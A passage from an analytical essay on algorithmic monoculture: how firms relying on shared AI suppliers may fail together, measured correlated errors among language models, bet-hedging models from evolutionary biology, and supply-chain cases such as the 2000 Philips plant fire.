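When both firms buy the list, the firm that hires second gets the second name, because its rival has already hired the first. Its own recruiter would have given it an independent opinion, which in many cases is worth having. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either is better, on average, than the second.

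Suppose Elm and Birch each need a payroll manager, and the three candidates are worth £30,000, £20,000 and £10,000 a year to either firm. A firm's own recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor does so 60%. The table gives the average value of each firm's hire under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

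| Who buys the vendor's ranking | Elm's hire | Birch's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | £22,415 | £22,415 |
| Only Elm | £22,815 | £22,271 |
| Both firms | £22,388 | £22,388 |

Birch and Elm each do better by buying the ranking, whatever the other does. So both buy it, and each ends up £27 worse off than if neither had. Between them they miss the best candidate 12.4% of the time, compared with 11.6% when each relies on its own recruiter.

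The loss in this example is tiny, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one, the firms do about 4% worse by sharing the algorithm. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, sharing it helps everyone. If it is only slightly better, one firm may buy it while the other keeps its recruiter. Under one common model of ranking, sharing makes no difference.

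Still, the model explains how rivals could come to depend on one vendor without any of them being careless. The firm that stays independent by keeping its own recruiter while its rival buys the ranking gets the worst result in the table. But the model includes no failures, so it can't show how often AI systems fail together.

### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. One set of answers came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other came from Stanford's HELM leaderboard and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

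| | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Even models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than the random figures, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But tempting answers don't as easily explain why some models agreed more than others. Two models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more often with others, even after allowing for company, and on HELM accuracy mattered more than company. Two HELM models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

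For competition, the more important number is how often a second model is wrong when the first one is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an indication. The best model in its test missed 9.5% of the questions, while only 1.6% of the questions were missed by all the models. At least one other model was right on about five in six of the questions the best model missed, so a customer let down by one firm could in principle have found a better one.

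It is hard to tell which model is right. When several models missed a question, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, which was worse than using the best model alone. If each model had been right 70% of the time and their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 95% of the time. An employer choosing a payroll firm has a similar problem, and could learn which firm was right only after the wages went out.

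*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Some of those questions may be very hard or have a faulty answer key, and the models are now old.

Shared mistakes also make it less useful for a careful firm to buy a second AI to check the first. Kim and colleagues had some models mark the answers of others, a common way to test AI systems cheaply. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. They often overrated models from their own company by more. So if Ash paid for a second AI to recheck its pay runs, that AI would tend to miss the errors both systems make.

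Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using real CVs and job descriptions but no real employers. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, the figure would have been 75%. Some of the rejected applicants were probably poor fits for the job, which would raise the 20% figure even without any mistakes. Firms also hired better people when they all used recent models from different companies than when they picked models at random, so in this market accuracy helped firms more than variety did.

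### Shared mistakes without a shared company

Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes mathematically how likely several models trained on one dataset are to all fail on the same case.

Suppose one worker in 10,000 has an unusual tax status, and five payroll firms train their systems on the same 10,000 workers' records. There is a 37% chance that the records include no such worker, which would leave all five systems without an example from which to learn the tax rule. If each firm collected its own 10,000 records, each would still have a 37% chance of lacking an example, but the chance that all five would lack one would be 0.7%. Sharing one dataset of 50,000 records would also reduce that chance to 0.7%.

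Retraining on the same records would not help, because the worker would still be missing from them. Cohen and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from failures caused by random choices during training, where retraining can give a different answer. Their proofs cover simplified learning problems and don't measure how much of the overlap between real language models comes from shared data.

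### Better models and correlated trades

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied decisions instead of exam answers. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They worked out how strongly each model traded to close the gap, removed that part of its behaviour, and measured how closely the remaining behaviour matched across the 21 pairs of models.

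Pairs of more capable models had more closely matching remainders, with capability measured by scores on a general knowledge test or by ratings from people who compared models' answers. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

The finding about companies is weak evidence because the paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so at most four of the 21 pairs of models could share a company. Kim and colleagues had thousands of pairs and did find a modest effect of company. The two studies agree more firmly about capability.

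The remainders are also not necessarily errors. Every model received the same price trends and analysts' views, which a sensible trader might respond to. Better models could match each other partly because they use the same information well.

The matching still limits what variety can achieve. If N models each have a remainder with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

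(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first part of the variance but not the second, which plays the same role as βp in the beta-factor model of pump failures. Ross and colleagues estimated the second part at 0.010, compared with a total variance of 0.021 for a single model, so even a very large group of these models would only about halve the variance.

The rest of their evidence comes from simulated markets. A single asset had a true value of 100, which rose to 120 and later fell to 90. Language-model traders bought and sold alongside traders who acted at random. The price followed the true value more closely as the share of language-model traders increased. The researchers then falsely told every language-model trader, in every round, that the fair-value signal was 25–30% too high. With only language-model traders in the market, the average pricing error was then five to seven times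 what random traders alone produced.

The common-mode argument is most plausible when a shared system is better on ordinary days and worse on a few terrible ones. But in this experiment the shared cause was the false commentary, and each market contained only one family of language models. The simulations therefore can't show whether a trader with a different model, or its own source of information, would have profited greatly from everyone else's mistake, which is the more important question for selection.

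### How many firms share a provider

The overlap between models matters less if firms already buy from the same company, since an outage or faulty update there would affect them all anyway. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three quarters of respondents already used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022, and the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of those named.

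These figures, like the 88% market share estimated for the three largest sellers of language models to businesses, measure concentration across a whole industry, not how many direct rivals use the same supplier for the same job. If those three sellers had equal shares and firms chose independently, two payroll firms would both use the same one of the three about a quarter of the time, and all five would less than 1% of the time. Unequal shares or a habit of copying rivals would raise both numbers, so these are minimums. But even in a highly concentrated market, customers may still be able to switch to a rival that uses a different supplier.

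Evidence about particular firms is thinner. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, studied 809 American financial institutions between 2018 and 2025 and concluded that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled", so that a fault in a popular AI model could affect many banks at once. Kikuchi counted a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mentioned generative AI. The main estimates link banks by size rather than by supplier, and show that a bank's returns tend to be higher when banks of similar size have adopted AI, especially among large banks.

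That result could mean that banks learn from each other, as Kikuchi explains it, but it is not evidence that they would fail together. His theory includes a term for how much two banks' AI suppliers overlap, but returns that rise together among banks of similar size are a poor substitute for knowing who the suppliers are.

Kikuchi also estimated that adopting generative AI cut banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points, and by 5.17 points at smaller banks. If this is right, firms that delegate to AI may start with higher costs than careful ones. He expects the drop to be temporary. Also, a bank that mentions AI in a filing may not have delegated much to it.

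### Losing the human fallback

Rivals can fail together even if each has a different AI supplier. Suppose all five payroll firms let go of the staff who knew how to work out wages by hand. If any of them then lost its AI system, it would have no manual process to fall back on.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model this process among investment firms. They define cognitive dependency as the weight a firm gives to its AI's judgement over its staff's. This weight rises when the AI seems more accurate than the staff and when rivals rely more on AI. The pressure to match rivals comes from the career concerns that Scharfstein and Stein described. The more a firm relies on AI, the faster its staff's judgement deteriorates. This makes the AI look better by comparison, so the firm relies on it still more.

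In one version of the model, skill fades without practice. Suppose a tenth of it fades each year, and full-time practice replaces exactly what an expert loses. If a firm's staff started at an expert level of 100 and handed everything to AI for ten years, their skill would fall to about 35. If they then went back to doing all the work themselves, they would need ten more years to reach about 77.

Meng and Chen conclude that if career pressure rises until firms abandon human judgement for AI, the firms won't switch back when the pressure returns to the level at which they switched. Their human alternative is worse by then, so the pressure has to fall further before they return. The longer firms have relied on AI, the further it has to fall.

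Meng and Chen assume this loss of skill in their model and do not measure it in investors. They cite research on pilots whose skills faded with automation and on how people forget what they don't practise. Their own data come from the holdings that 10,957 American investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. The larger managers' portfolios became slightly more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Many things other than AI could have caused that rise, and it doesn't show whether analysts can still do without the software.

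Meng and Chen also ran a test that bears on within-type correlation. During market stress, the differences in returns between pairs of non-AI investors were 1.41 times as large as in calm periods. For pairs of investors that disclosed using AI, the ratio was 1.08, which was not significantly different from 1. Meng and Chen read this as a sign that AI users make the same errors in calm and stressed markets, but they admit that the test is weak because the data are quarterly and cover few crises. The test also compares AI users only with each other, so it doesn't measure cross-type correlation.

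Ash's older payroll program is useful only if somebody can run it. If the other four firms stop training clerks, Ash may struggle to hire replacements when its own retire, even though it never stopped paying for them. That shortage would take years to develop, however, and until then Ash would be the only firm able to pay people during an outage.

### The case for monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. Raghavan also co-developed the 2021 model. They consider three objections: that monoculture shuts some people out of every opportunity, that it changes how much people can improve their own prospects, and that it wastes information. They warn against settling the question by analogy with crops.

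Much of their reply to the first objection does not apply to joint failure. They point out that the number of jobs in hiring is fixed, so if a shared algorithm turns one person down, somebody else gets the job. But when a supplier's fault stops every pay run, no other workers receive the money instead.

Human decision-makers also make correlated errors. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, and Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes as strangers at another university. Replacing human judgement with a shared AI therefore raises the correlation between firms by less than critics suggest when they compare it with independent decision-makers, as they often do. This is a reason to doubt that AI makes things much worse, but it also means that competition was already a weaker corrective than its defenders suppose.

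Hedden and Raghavan also expect the market to limit the damage. If every competitor relies on one algorithm, a firm can profit by finding good candidates the algorithm overlooks. They cite a result that the best possible outcome in such a market is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by pursuing their own interests. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a hiring market and concludes that monoculture in that market does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

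This is a version of the argument that accidents will correct recklessness, and it is a good argument in the case of hiring. Overlooked candidates are small opportunities that come up every day, so a firm with better information profits from them every year. But a fallback for a rare supplier failure earns nothing in most years, and a careful firm may lose its customers or give up on the fallback before the failure comes. A bound of two also allows an outcome half as good as the best one.

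Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single system could combine many algorithms and match or beat a market in which each firm has its own. In their simulations with 1,000 job candidates, a combined system made the best hires, followed closely by separate algorithms, with one ordinary shared algorithm some way behind. The simulated algorithms made independent errors, though, and the Colombian law test suggests that real models gain much less from voting. A combined system would also be another shared dependency for every firm, and an outage would stop all of its parts at once. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that building one would be practical.

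The objection they find most compelling concerns learning over time. In their simulations, people who all saw the same record of past results were less likely than people split into separate groups to discover which of two options was better, because an unlucky start could put everyone off the better one. An industry in which every firm follows the same AI's advice could likewise miss a safer way of working because no firm had tried it for long enough.

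## Why joint failures can still favour careful firms

The overlap between AI systems is a reason to expect delegating firms to fail together. If careful firms escape them, joint failures caused by a shared supplier could harm delegating firms more than the same number of separate accidents would. Evolutionary biologists worked out why while studying organisms that live with unpredictable weather.

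Bet-hedging is a strategy that accepts a lower average result in return for a steadier one. A plant that grows moderately well in any weather is hedging if a plant suited to wet years would do better on average. The careful payroll firms may be doing something similar. They grow 5% in every year that no failure reaches them, while delegating firms grow 12% in ordinary years and shrink by half in the one year in ten when they fail.

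### Arithmetic and geometric growth

A firm that grows by half one year and shrinks by half the next ends at three quarters of its original size, even though the arithmetic mean of its growth factors, 1.5 and 0.5, is 1.00. The geometric mean captures this loss because it multiplies the yearly factors together and takes the root for the number of years, which here is the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87 a year. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains that a family line's success over many generations follows the geometric mean because reproduction is multiplicative. A firm's revenue growth is multiplicative too.

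A group grows at its geometric mean rate if its members have their bad years together, and at its arithmetic mean rate if their bad years are independent. In *Risky business*, Robson, Bergstrom and Pritchard (1999) applied this distinction between aggregate and idiosyncratic risk to reproduction. Other things being equal, a population grows faster in the long run if the risk it faces is idiosyncratic.

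Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, set out the reasoning for individuals that each leave x offspring with probability m(x). If the draws are independent and the population is large, good and bad luck balance out within each generation, and the long-run growth rate is

ln Σ m(x) x

If everyone has the same luck, the population multiplies by a different x in each generation, and the rate is

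Σ m(x) ln x

The second expression is lower whenever x varies, because a logarithm falls more for a loss than it rises for an equal gain.

If 1,000 delegating firms of equal size fail independently, then in a typical year 900 of them grow by 12% and 100 shrink by half. The group grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.12 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.058, compared with 1.05 for the careful firms. Many of the customers who leave the failed firms go to other delegating firms that had a good year.

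Suppose the delegating firms all fail in the same years, and the careful firms escape. Each delegating firm still has a one in ten chance of failing in any year, but the group's long-run growth factor is 1.12^0.9 × 0.5^0.1 = 1.033 a year, so the careful firms outgrow them. One such failure wipes out the lead that delegating firms build in about eleven and a half ordinary years.

Whether firms fail together or separately decides which firms win only when failures come in between 8% and about 11.3% of years. Below that range, delegating firms win even when they fail together, and above it, careful firms win even when their rivals fail separately. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* points out that playing safe counts as bet-hedging only if it lowers the expected result. Above 11.3%, caution raises the expected result,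 so no argument about correlation is needed to explain why careful firms win. Ten or twenty years of records are too few to tell an 8% failure rate from an 11% one.

Robson and Samuelson also discuss a result by Robatto and Szentes that seems to contradict theirs, in which joint risk does no harm in a simple model of continuous growth. The two results use different benchmarks. In continuous rates, delegating firms grow at 11.3% in an ordinary year and −69.3% in a failure year, which averages 3.3%, and a group that fails together grows at exactly that rate. In yearly factors, the average is 1.058, and the group grows more slowly than that. The choice of benchmark doesn't change the comparison with careful firms, whose continuous rate of 4.9% is higher than the group's 3.3%.

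In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes also distinguish changes in the environment, which alter birth and death rates, from natural disasters, which suddenly cut a population. A supplier's failure that halves firms within weeks is more like a disaster. Such halvings, arriving at random about once a decade, reduce a group's long-run annual growth rate by about 6.9 percentage points if they strike everyone at once, and by 5 points if they strike firms at different times.

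### How much correlation careful firms need

Real delegating firms would fail together some of the time and separately the rest. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, derived a measure of long-term fitness for such mixtures:

r = μ − ρη²/2 − (1 − ρ)η²/N

Here μ and η² are the mean and variance of the number of offspring that an individual of the type leaves, over all places and years. The within-type correlation ρ is the correlation between the offspring numbers of two randomly chosen members of the type in the same generation. N is the size of the whole population, which stays constant because only N offspring find a place. When two types compete, the one with the higher r has a much better chance of spreading from a single individual to the whole population.

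The formula combines two results that the biologist John Gillespie published in the 1970s. When ρ is 0, members of a type have independent luck, and the type's penalty for variance is only η²/N. When ρ is 1, they all have the same luck, and the penalty is η²/2 however large the population is. In a population of 500, the penalty is therefore 250 times as large when luck is shared as when it is independent.

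Schreiber's example has three types of organism in a place where half of all conditions are dry and half are wet. One type is suited to dry conditions and another to wet conditions. The third type produces offspring of which a quarter are dry specialists and three quarters are wet specialists, whatever the weather. The table gives offspring numbers on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

| | Dry specialist | Wet specialist | Mixed type |
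|---|---|---|---|
| Dry conditions | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Wet conditions | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Variance between individuals | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| Variance between years, if all share the weather | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.009 |

If each individual has its own weather, the wet specialist wins at any population size because it has the highest average and the lowest variance. If everyone has the same weather each year, each type's average falls by half its variance between years. The mixed type then wins, with 0.789 against the wet specialist's 0.780. It never has a really bad year because, whatever the weather, some of its members are suited to it.

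For conditions in between, Schreiber varied the correlation between the weather two individuals experience in the same year. In a population of 500, the mixed type wins once that correlation exceeds about 0.4. Smaller populations require a higher correlation, about 0.73 for five individuals according to the formula. This is because individuals of the mixed type vary slightly more than those of the wet specialist, and that variation matters more in small populations.

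For the delegating firms, μ is 1.058 and η² is about 0.035, while the careful firms have a μ of 1.05 and no variance. In a large industry, Schreiber's formula puts the threshold at a correlation of about 0.46. But the formula suits small fluctuations, and a firm halving in size is a large one. If some failures hit every delegating firm at once and the rest strike firms separately, calculating growth directly gives a threshold of about 0.31. At that threshold, roughly a third of the delegating firms' failures are shared.

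In the comparison with Elm, Ash's checks also stopped being worthwhile once more than a third of failures were shared, but the match is a coincidence. The shared failures in that comparison hit Ash too. When shared failures miss the careful firm, it benefits from their making up a higher fraction of all failures.

### When the careful firms fail too

Schreiber's formula has no term for how closely the two types' fortunes match. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, give a formula that does. It predicts the average change in a type's share from one generation to the next:

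E[Δq₁] = q₁q₂ { (μ₁ − μ₂) + q₂ρ₂σ₂² − q₁ρ₁σ₁² + (q₁ − q₂)ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ }

Let type 1 be the delegating firms and type 2 the careful ones. Their shares of the market are q₁ and q₂, their average growth factors are μ₁ and μ₂, and the variances of a single firm's growth are σ₁² and σ₂². The within-type correlations are ρ₁ and ρ₂, and the cross-type correlation is ρ₁₂.

If the careful firms never fail, σ₂ is zero, and two of the three variance terms vanish. If the delegating firms all fail together, ρ₁ is 1, and the expression in the large brackets becomes 0.008 − 0.035q₁. Delegating firms can expect to lose share once they have more than about 23% of the market. Their own swings count against them in proportion to their share, because a type of firm that already has most of the market can gain little more in a good year but can lose a great deal in a bad one.

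Below 23%, delegating firms can expect to gain share in the next year, even though their long-run growth is lower. The expected share averages over possible next years, many of which have no failure. Over a long enough run, a failure eventually halves the firms' size, and they have to grow from there.

Now suppose the failures hit careful firms just as hard. Write σ² for the variance of both types, and ρ for all three correlations. The variance terms become

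q₂ρσ² − q₁ρσ² + (q₁ − q₂)ρσ² = 0

Only the difference in average growth is left. When every firm in the running example loses the same proportion in a failure, delegating firms average 1.058 and careful firms 0.992, so delegating firms gain. The variances differ slightly, but at equal market shares this offsets only about 0.002 of the 0.066 gap. Bet-hedging theory therefore gives the same result as the common-mode argument when the two types fail together and equally badly, which is the case that argument describes.

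A high cross-type correlation is necessary for that but not sufficient, because correlation measures whether firms have bad years together, not how bad those years are. Suppose careful firms shrink by 10% in every year that delegating firms halve. The cross-type correlation is then 1, yet the careful firms' long-run growth is 1.034, just above the delegating firms' 1.033.

Careful firms gain little from failing in different years than delegating firms if they fail as often and as badly. The variance terms would then favour whichever type was smaller, which might slow the spread of delegation. But each type's long-run growth depends on its own failures, not on when the other type fails. Careful firms would still shrink by about 3% a year while delegating firms grew.

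Starrfelt and Kokko describe their formula as an approximation that is useful mainly for building intuition. It uses only averages and variances, which describe rare, severe failures poorly because the risk is lopsided.

### Two meanings of caution

A careful payroll firm can have staff recheck pay runs and limit what its AI supplier's system may change, or it can avoid depending on the supplier by keeping an older program that its own clerks can run. These two forms of caution cost about the same in a quiet year but produce very different results when the supplier fails. The table gives long-run growth in the running example for several cases.

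| What happens in a failure year | Careful firms | Delegating firms |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating firms fail separately, careful firms escape | 1.050 | 1.058 |
| Delegating firms halve together, careful firms escape | 1.050 | 1.033 |
| All fail together, careful firms shrink by a quarter | 1.015 | 1.033 |
| All fail together, all lose the same proportion | 0.969 | 1.033 |

Checks that cut the careful firms' loss from a half to a quarter are not enough for them to break even. They must shrink by no more than about 11% when delegating firms shrink by half. Rechecking against the supplier's own tables would not come close to that. Rechecking against tax tables that the firm compiled itself might, but that is partly a way to avoid depending on the supplier.

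The biologists Starrfelt and Kokko describe a conservative hedger, a plant with a fitness of 0.785 in every year. Its average fitness is lower than the dry-year specialist's 0.79 or the wet-year specialist's 0.80. But the specialists' geometric means are only 0.762 and 0.775, so the steady plant replaces them both. The older payroll program similarly gives up some growth in ordinary years to avoid a terrible one.

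Their diversified hedger produces both kinds of specialist in every generation. Its individuals vary about as much as the specialists do, but they do not all fail at once. A group of payroll firms that use different suppliers is similar.

If careful firms spread themselves over many independent suppliers but failed as often as the delegating firms and lost the same proportion, their growth factor as a group would be 0.992 a year. That is well below the delegating firms' 1.033, because the careful firms would still be paying for checks that didn't prevent the losses. To be independent of a supplier, a firm needs something that works when the supplier fails. A second supplier that is just as likely to fail is a poor substitute unless the firm can switch to it in time.

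Delegating firms can gain much more by dividing themselves among many suppliers. Their growth as a group would then move from 1.033 towards 1.058, and they would overtake the careful firms. Robson and colleagues argue that sexual reproduction can help a lineage in the same way, since varied offspring turn aggregate risk into something closer to idiosyncratic risk. A regulator who persuaded the industry to use more suppliers would make nationwide payroll failures rarer, and might also remove the one advantage careful firms had.

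### Waiting for the failure

Careful firms have to survive until the failure comes. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) simulates animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Three in four generations are sunny, and in those, valley nests yield three offspring and plateau nests none. In rainy generations, the yields are reversed. Always choosing the valley gives the highest expected number of offspring, but the behaviour that grows fastest in the long run is to choose the valley with 75% probability.

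Each type started with ten animals. After thirteen generations, the type that always nested in the valley numbered 15.9 million, and the type that mixed its nesting sites numbered 31,149. In the fourteenth generation, rain killed all the valley nesters. By generation 25, the mixed type had reached 174 million.

The valley nesters had been lucky, since the chance of thirteen sunny generations in a row is about 2%. But anyone who compared the two types at any point before the rain would have thought the mixed type a failure. In a real market, many customers, lenders and job applicants would have acted on that comparison.

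Payroll firms would have a milder version of this problem. The next table assumes that the two types start with half the market each, and that every failure halves the delegating firms and does not affect the careful ones.

| Failures in ten years | Chance | Careful firms' final share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 34% |
| One | 39% | 54% |
| Two | 19% | 72% |

So there is about a one in three chance that careful firms spend a decade shrinking from half the market to a third of it without benefiting from their caution. Their eventual advantage also builds slowly, because they outgrow the delegating firms by only 1.6% a year on average. At that rate, they would take about 136 years to go from half the market to nine tenths. After thirty years there would still be a 41% chance that delegating firms had the larger share, so the "long run" in these results can be longer than most industries stay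 recognisable.

Owners may not prefer the type of firm that wins in the long run. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, note that investors know the geometric mean as the Kelly criterion, a rule for making a portfolio grow as fast as possible over time. The rule suits only investors with one particular attitude to risk. An owner who cares about the expected value of the business would pick a delegating firm, whose expected size in ten years is 1.76 times its present size, against 1.63 times for a careful firm. That expectation is the same whether or not its rivals fail alongside it. Capital could therefore keep flowing to delegating firms even if they would lose in the end.

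### How far firms behave like organisms

*On geometric mean fitness* (Autzen and Okasha, 2022) describes the simplest setting for geometric-mean fitness as a large population of asexual organisms of two heritable types, in which each generation replaces the last and crowding does not limit growth. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume that offspring behave exactly as their parents did. Firms depart from all of these assumptions, and the departures do not all change the result in the same direction.

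Owners of careful firms can copy the faster-growing firms and switch to delegation. If 5% of the careful firms' business switched each year, their share would fall from half to about 20% after ten years without a joint failure, compared with 34% if none switched. A failure in the eleventh year would then raise their share only to about a third.

A firm may gain little by buying a fallback program after a supplier's failure and cancelling it after a few quiet years. Brennan and Lo show that a type grows faster if its choices track what is about to happen, which is their definition of intelligence. If failures come at random, the firm's choices can't track them, so its timing gives it no protection and it will have the fallback for some failures but not others. It would do better if failures gave some warning, for example if a supplier had a run of small faults before a large one.

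The number of firms matters too. Starrfelt and Kokko explain independent risk with a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or split them between two. If each nest has an even chance of flooding, she can expect one surviving offspring either way. In a large population the choice doesn't matter, because the mothers' losses and successes cancel out.

Three delegating firms are too few for independent failures to give them much advantage over careful firms. If Cedar, Dogwood and Elm failed independently and had equal shares of their group's business at the start of every year, the group's long-run growth would be about 1.052, hardly more than the careful firms' 1.05. Their shares would not stay equal, either. A payroll firm that doubles in size is still one firm, unlike an animal's two offspring, which can live or die separately. As the luckiest of the three came to dominate, the group's growth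 would drift down towards 1.033, the same as if all three failed together. In a small industry, then, careful firms might outgrow their rivals even if those rivals don't share a supplier, but it might take longer.

The biology is also a less reliable guide when there are few firms. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* points out that chance can wipe out a population that would persist if every year were average. With only two careful firms, Ash and Birch, one retirement or takeover could eliminate the type before any failure showed the value of its caution.

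Delegating firms probably also face some of what Heller and Robson (2020) call heritable risk, in which the offspring of successful parents tend to succeed as well. This favours delegation, because heritable risk produces faster long-run growth than either independent or joint risk. A firm that avoids accidents because its engineers set up the system well is likely to avoid them next year too. In the extreme case, the same tenth of delegating firms would fail every year and the others never would. The accident-prone firms would soon dwindle, and the group's growth would approach 12%. Competition would then have selected for competent delegation rather than caution.

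Joint risk does not always lower long-run growth, even among organisms. When Robson and Samuelson let birth and death rates vary with age, they found that rare joint changes in birth rates raised long-run growth relative to the average at young ages and lowered it at old ages. Rare joint changes in death rates raised it at any age. Firms have no reproductive ages, but they do have delays, such as the time between hiring clerks and winning the customers to pay for them, and nobody seems to have worked out how those delays affect the comparison.

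The models also leave out customers who switch firms quickly after a failure. In the table of ten-year outcomes, a failure shrinks delegating firms, but none of their lost business goes to the careful firms. If the failure came in the tenth year and half of the lost business moved to Ash and Birch, their share would rise to about 63% instead of 54%. To accept all of it, they would have to grow by half in a single year, which means finding clerks who can run the older program while every other payroll firm is looking for them too.

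## Who lost and who gained when a shared supplier failed

The growth tables rest on assumptions about how badly a supplier's failure hurts each type of firm. Past failures are better evidence. In several of them, rivals that relied on the same supplier recovered at very different speeds. If the faster firms then took customers from the slower ones, the premise that a shared failure leaves firms' relative positions unchanged is false in those cases.

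### The fire at the Philips plant

In March 2000, lightning started a small fire at a Philips chip plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Staff put it out within minutes, but smoke and water spoiled the clean rooms and chips meant for millions of mobile phones. Two of the plant's largest customers were Nokia and Ericsson, which competed directly in handsets.

Philips first told both companies to expect a delay of about a week. Nokia's managers began checking on the plant daily. When the delay grew to weeks, they pressed Philips to make the chips in its other factories and redesigned some of them so that other manufacturers could supply them. Ericsson had dropped backup suppliers to save money, and it reacted later. By then Nokia had claimed most of the spare capacity.

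*Systemic Supply Chain Risk* (Sheffi and Lynn, 2014) counts this as a case where one company faced a threat to its existence while the rest of its industry carried on. Nokia recovered quickly, and over about a year its share of the handset market rose from 27% to 30% while Ericsson's fell from 12% to 9%. Nokia's share therefore went from 2.25 times Ericsson's to 3.3 times. A shock that reduced both companies' sales by the same proportion would have left that ratio unchanged.

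Ericsson resembles a delegating firm, since it had saved the cost of independence, and Nokia resembles a careful one. Contrary to the common-mode argument, preparation still helped even though both firms used the same supplier.

Nokia's apparent advantage from preparation may be partly due to its size, because Philips had more reason to help its larger customer first. Sheffi and Lynn probably overstate the fire's effect when they write that it caused Ericsson to leave the handset business, because Ericsson's phones were already selling poorly and the company moved the business into a joint venture with Sony in 2001. People also retell this story because the two companies' fortunes diverged so sharply. A fire that delayed both rivals equally would be retold less, so famous cases tend to overstate how often preparation helps.

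### When car makers share a parts supplier

The car industry has two less dramatic cases that are useful to compare. In 1997 a fire destroyed a plant where Aisin made brake valves for Toyota, and every Toyota plant in Japan stopped. Other Japanese car makers were unaffected. Ten years later an earthquake closed a plant where Riken made piston rings costing $1.50 each. Toyota stopped production again, at dozens of plants, but this time Nissan, Honda and Fuji Heavy Industries, the maker of Subaru, stopped production too.

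Sheffi and Lynn explain that, in the years between, Japanese manufacturers had begun buying more parts from outside their own groups of allied companies. A failure that would once have stopped one car maker could now stop four. The common-mode argument depends on this change from separate failures to shared ones.

Even the separate failure did little for Toyota's rivals. After the 1997 Aisin fire, other car makers helped Toyota recover, and it was soon building cars again. Toyota probably lost few sales in such a short stoppage. The fire should have favoured companies that did not depend on Aisin, but because the stoppage was so short, it is weak evidence that separate failures correct anyone.

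When Hurricane Katrina flooded the only American plant making Folgers coffee in 2005, its owner, Procter & Gamble, could not make or distribute the coffee for three weeks, and other brands filled the gap. Sheffi and Lynn attribute the company's frantic effort to restart the plant to competitors that were ready to take its customers. If the flood had stopped every brand, that pressure would have been weaker.

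Sheffi and Lynn argue that individual firms are not always very worried about disruptions to their whole industry, because their competitors will probably suffer too. Their example is AT&T after the storm Sandy in 2012, which damaged the landlines that every mobile network in Manhattan depended on. AT&T's technology chief told the *Wall Street Journal* that all carriers had been hit hard, and that AT&T's own drive tests had found a negligible difference in performance. The comparison didn't help customers trying to make calls, but it was a reasonable defence of AT&T's position in the market.

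The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan produced a more mixed result. Toyota and Honda had long stoppages, while Nissan resumed production quickly. Sheffi and Lynn think that if the disruption had lasted, other manufacturers would have gained share. Merck's plant in Japan was the world's only source of a shimmering pigment used by General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, BMW and Volkswagen. They had no substitute, so some buyers could not get their car in a certain colour. Market concentration is therefore a poor guide to the harm a supplier can do.

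A firm may not know which suppliers it depends on. Three days after the 2011 disaster, General Motors had identified 390 part numbers at risk. Eleven weeks later the count peaked at 5,850, because the problems were at its suppliers' suppliers, whose names it often did not know. General Motors still avoided any meaningful loss of production, thanks to a large effort by its engineers and suppliers. But even a company that chose its direct suppliers carefully could easily have shared an indirect supplier with every rival.

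### Car dealers and airlines

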